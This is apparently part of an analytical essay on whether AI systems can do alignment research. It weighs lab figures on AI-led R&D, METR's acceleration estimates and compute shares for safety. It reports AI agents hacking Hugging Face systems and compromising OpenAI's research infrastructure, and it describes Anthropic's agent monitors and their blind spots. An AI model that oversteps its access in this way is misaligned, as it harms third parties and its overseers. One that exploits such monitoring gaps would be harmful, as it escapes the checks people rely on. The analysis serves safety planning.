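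People who want to prepare for AI assistance should therefore probably work on tests for failures that lack good benchmarks, or on ways to get AI systems doing research to abandon a bad approach, rather than on training methods for failures that already have good benchmarks. The evidence for building tests is moderately good. The evidence for working on how to get AI systems to abandon bad approaches is mostly that the obvious remedies, such as AI reviewers and instructions to explore for longer, didn't work.

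None of these experiments compared careful and careless human preparation for the same open-ended alignment problem, which is the case that matters most to premise 2. Such a test could give several AI teams a problem like predicting whether a model has learned the wrong goal. Some teams would get a one-sentence question, and others would get a full statement, written by people, with known false solutions and a stopping rule. Experts would grade the results without knowing which version each team got. A third group of teams should get a full statement written by an AI system. If they did as well as the teams with the human-written statement, the preparation would be useful, but people wouldn't need to do it.

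## What the laboratories' record shows

In the experiments, researchers chose the problems and prepared them for the AI systems. A company's everyday use of AI is better evidence of how much research the systems do without this setup, and of whether anyone assigns them to alignment work. Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on this in September 2026. Two months earlier, a serious incident had tested how OpenAI responds when its agents misbehave.

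### How much of the work AI systems do

Anthropic reported that as of August, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind this figure, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full automation). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can do most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of Anthropic's work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

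The share of work that Claude leads grew quickly. Globaia, a data-visualisation project, lists it as 1, 3, 12, 14, 22 and 26 per cent for the months from March to August. Anthropic divided its work into 378 kinds of task and used its own Claude models to rate them from internal records such as Slack messages. These ratings matched staff ratings exactly 59 per cent of the time and were within one level 97 per cent of the time. But "collaborates" and "leads" are only one level apart, so the 97 per cent can include ratings that confused the two. People find the distinction hard too, and two employees rating the same task agreed exactly only 35 per cent of the time. Random errors are unlikely to explain a rise from 1 to 26 per cent, but if Claude tends to confuse the two levels, the latest figure could be much too high or too low.

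The index supports premise 1, that AI systems will supply most of the labour. It is weaker evidence that assistance will succeed, because it covers all AI research and development, and Anthropic's alignment work could be more or less automated than the rest. In Epoch's own survey of 62 research tasks, AI typically leads at writing code, generating training data and launching training runs, while people still choose what to work on and what to release. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were also much worse at choosing among ideas than at engineering.

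OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January, but over half of their successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier made these judgements, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This omission probably excludes a lot of conceptual research, where it is hard to tell whether an agent has succeeded.

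Checking may limit AI labour more than interventions do. If half of all six-hour tasks needed one 15-minute intervention, one person could support 64 tasks a day, or 48 workdays of AI labour. If that person also had to spend an hour checking each result, the limit would fall to about seven tasks, or five workdays. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how faster checking could make far more AI labour usable, which supports premise 2.

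### How much faster research is going

Hours of AI labour don't show how much faster a company makes progress. OpenAI's agents do 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI delegates, not how many researchers its agents could replace.

The best outside evidence on speed came in November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and is confident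 that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. AI mostly helped human researchers and did little of the important work entirely by itself.

Other ways of measuring the speed-up give very different answers. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculates that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output if the newer code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

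| Measure at Anthropic | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's own estimates in informal polls | 12 times as productive | People answered with little effort, and faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast |
| Code merged per day | 8 times as much code, or more than twice the output per researcher | Newer code may be wordier or worse |
| Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models | Progress 1.9 times as fast | The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check |
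| The same, with other companies' models added | Progress 1.4 times as fast | Other companies may have tuned earlier models more closely to the benchmarks |

The staff estimates deserve the least weight. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

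METR's conclusion is also hard to check because Anthropic had the right to redact the public report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to verify, but argues in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details could show other companies how to go faster.

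AI Futures Project used METR's findings to update its forecasts. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the gain, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Safety research would then go about 1.4 times as fast under Greenblatt and Larsen's rough x^0.6 rule. A developer could slow capabilities research by about a fifth to let safety research keep pace, a much smaller slowdown than in their example of a 15-fold speed-up. But METR's estimate covers only capabilities, so the 1.4 figure is a rough calculation rather than a measurement.

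All six forecasters at AI Futures Project now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as a system that can do all of an AI company's coding and matches its best people in research judgement. They call the analysis highly preliminary. If the present pace holds, progress in 2027 will equal roughly two years at the old rate, but if each improvement speeds up the next, their model predicts four to five years' worth. METR's data fit both possibilities.

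Faster progress strengthens premise 1 and leaves less time for research without AI help. In the earlier example, if the chance of success where assistance fails dropped from 0.03 to 0.02, the advantage of the project for the world where assistance works would rise from about 7 times to 11. With less time to prepare, a test that takes two years to build might not be ready before the handoff, but one that takes three months could still be useful.

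### Whether companies would use the labour for alignment

Even trustworthy AI systems that can do research won't help much with alignment if companies assign them to other work. Sceptics of the laboratories' plans expect this because AI companies already employ many people who could do alignment research, yet have most of their researchers make AI more capable. The sceptics ask why, if it will make sense to assign most AI researchers to alignment, it doesn't make sense to assign most human researchers to it now.

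Competition is the obvious explanation, and it won't disappear when AI systems become as capable as human researchers. The leading company's nearest rival will probably be only a few months behind, so the leader can again say that it can't risk slowing down, and it could keep saying this until its systems are powerful enough to kill everyone.

A company might reply that today's systems are not very dangerous and that it will change its priorities when they are. This is a coherent plan, especially if AI labour will make later alignment research much cheaper. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the company really intends to change its priorities later. The sceptics would trust the promise more if companies were already giving up some progress for safety.

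Another reply is that priorities may not have to change. If a company devotes 5 per cent of its resources to alignment now and keeps that share when the researchers are AIs, alignment will get more labour as the systems become more capable. Alignment research might even speed up more than capabilities research, if a shortage of computing power slows capabilities research more. METR's findings count slightly against this, since it saw no sign that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop capabilities progress in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Whether a constant share is enough also depends on how quickly alignment gets harder, which nobody knows.

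The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that safety work took up roughly 6 per cent of Anthropic's computing for AI research during one sample week in July. The share was 12 per cent for research carried out by AI itself. Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capabilities equally as capabilities work, so the true shares may be somewhat higher. OpenAI published no such split in its September account.

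The figures fit the sceptics' expectation that most AI labour will go to capabilities. But that week, AI-driven research was more focused on safety than Anthropic's research as a whole. One week is too short to establish a trend, and shares of computing power may differ from shares of labour, because a safety team reading transcripts needs fewer chips than a team training a large model. Globaia also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached conclusions about it.

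If 12 per cent of the 10,000 researcher-years in the earlier example went to alignment, the field would get 1,200. If each doubling of research adds 3 percentage points to the chance of success, raising the share to 24 per cent would add 3 points, and so would preparation that made the original labour twice as useful. Raising the share from 12 to just 13 per cent would add about 0.35 points, as much as making the labour 8 per cent more useful. Someone who could persuade a company to change its allocation might therefore achieve more than someone who improved its tools.

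### Whether the systems are trustworthy

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI's models hacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a startup, in July 2026. OpenAI also found that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and on 20 July it temporarily shut down a service it used for training.

The incident is evidence against the idea that AI assistance will succeed no matter what people do, because agents capable enough to help with research were also capable of serious harm. It does not show that the agents were scheming.

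The incident could still increase the value of preparation. In the example with four kinds of world, preparation was worth 0.4 points. That rises to 0.6 if the incident moves ten percentage points of probability from the worlds where assistance succeeds anyway to those where it needs preparation, but stays at 0.4 if those points go to the hopeless worlds instead. Someone who becomes more pessimistic about AI assistance after the incident may therefore have more reason to work on it.

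One incident is also unlikely to change the comparison between the two main worlds much. Suppose someone gives assistance an even chance of working and thinks an incident like this is twice as likely in worlds where it fails. The probability that assistance works then falls from 50 to 33 per cent, and the project for that world is 3.6 times as valuable as the alternative, down from 7.2. The two projects would be equally valuable only if the incident were about seven times as likely where assistance fails. One break-in seems too little evidence for a ratio that high, since developers would probably have accidents even in worlds where assistance eventually works.

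Routine monitoring provides a larger sample. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. A monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked more than 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Further automated review narrows these to about 50 for people to examine.

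A low rate of blocked actions is encouraging, but it depends on what the monitor can detect. The first monitor mainly checks for fast, irreversible harm, such as an agent copying a model out of the company. An agent that draws a false conclusion from an alignment experiment may never do anything that looks dangerous. AI systems also do nearly all of the sorting of transcripts, so if they miss the same errors as the agents, people will probably never see the transcripts that contain them.

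OpenAI acknowledges that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. It also says it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully automates its own improvement while staying aligned. If monitoring gets harder, people will notice fewer failures in time to recover from them. This lowers the chance of a good outcome in worlds where AI assistance fails, and makes independent ways to check AI research more valuable.

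### What developers did after the incident

OpenAI's response is some evidence on whether a developer will spend lead time on safety. It paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it made its research environments more secure and extended its monitoring. Between 20 July and 6 August, it used most of its computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models for runs meant to test the safety and security improvements.

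OpenAI imposed further restrictions on 7 August, after preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. The following week, the computing power for reinforcement learning fell by another 59 per cent for Astra-class models. But it rose by 17 per cent for other models, making up for about 85 per cent of the reduction. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 per cent, so restricting one model did little to reduce training overall. OpenAI suggests that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to the computing power that restrictions free up.

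This is some evidence that a company will accept delays when its systems have done visible damage, but much weaker evidence that it would spend several months on alignment because of a risk nobody has yet seen. OpenAI also spent much of the time on security, which makes AI researchers safer to use but doesn't by itself produce alignment research.

How a developer uses a pause matters as much as how long it lasts. A developer that put all its AI labour into alignment for two weeks would do as much alignment research as it would in about 17 weeks with 12 per cent of that labour. A developer could therefore prepare a list of alignment projects to start on the day it restricts a model, so that the freed computing power doesn't go to another model by default.

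Senior people at both companies have also asked for a slowdown. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to make safety rules mandatory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

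METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled doesn't establish that the company ignored its own advice, because METR compared the year from October 2025 with earlier years, and most of that year came before Amodei's essay. Anthropic did finish training another unreleased model in September or October, though it may have started before the essay appeared. The finding shows how much speed Anthropic would have to give up to follow the advice, but we can't infer from it whether the company will do so.

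There are commercial and strategic reasons to doubt that Anthropic will give up much. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the company plans to sell shares to the public in November, in what could be the largest such offering ever. AI Futures Project thinks China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher and follow within a few months. If so, one company's restraint would gain only a short time unless others joined it or it protected its methods well. That makes security and international agreements more valuable, and favours alignment methods that a developer can apply within weeks.
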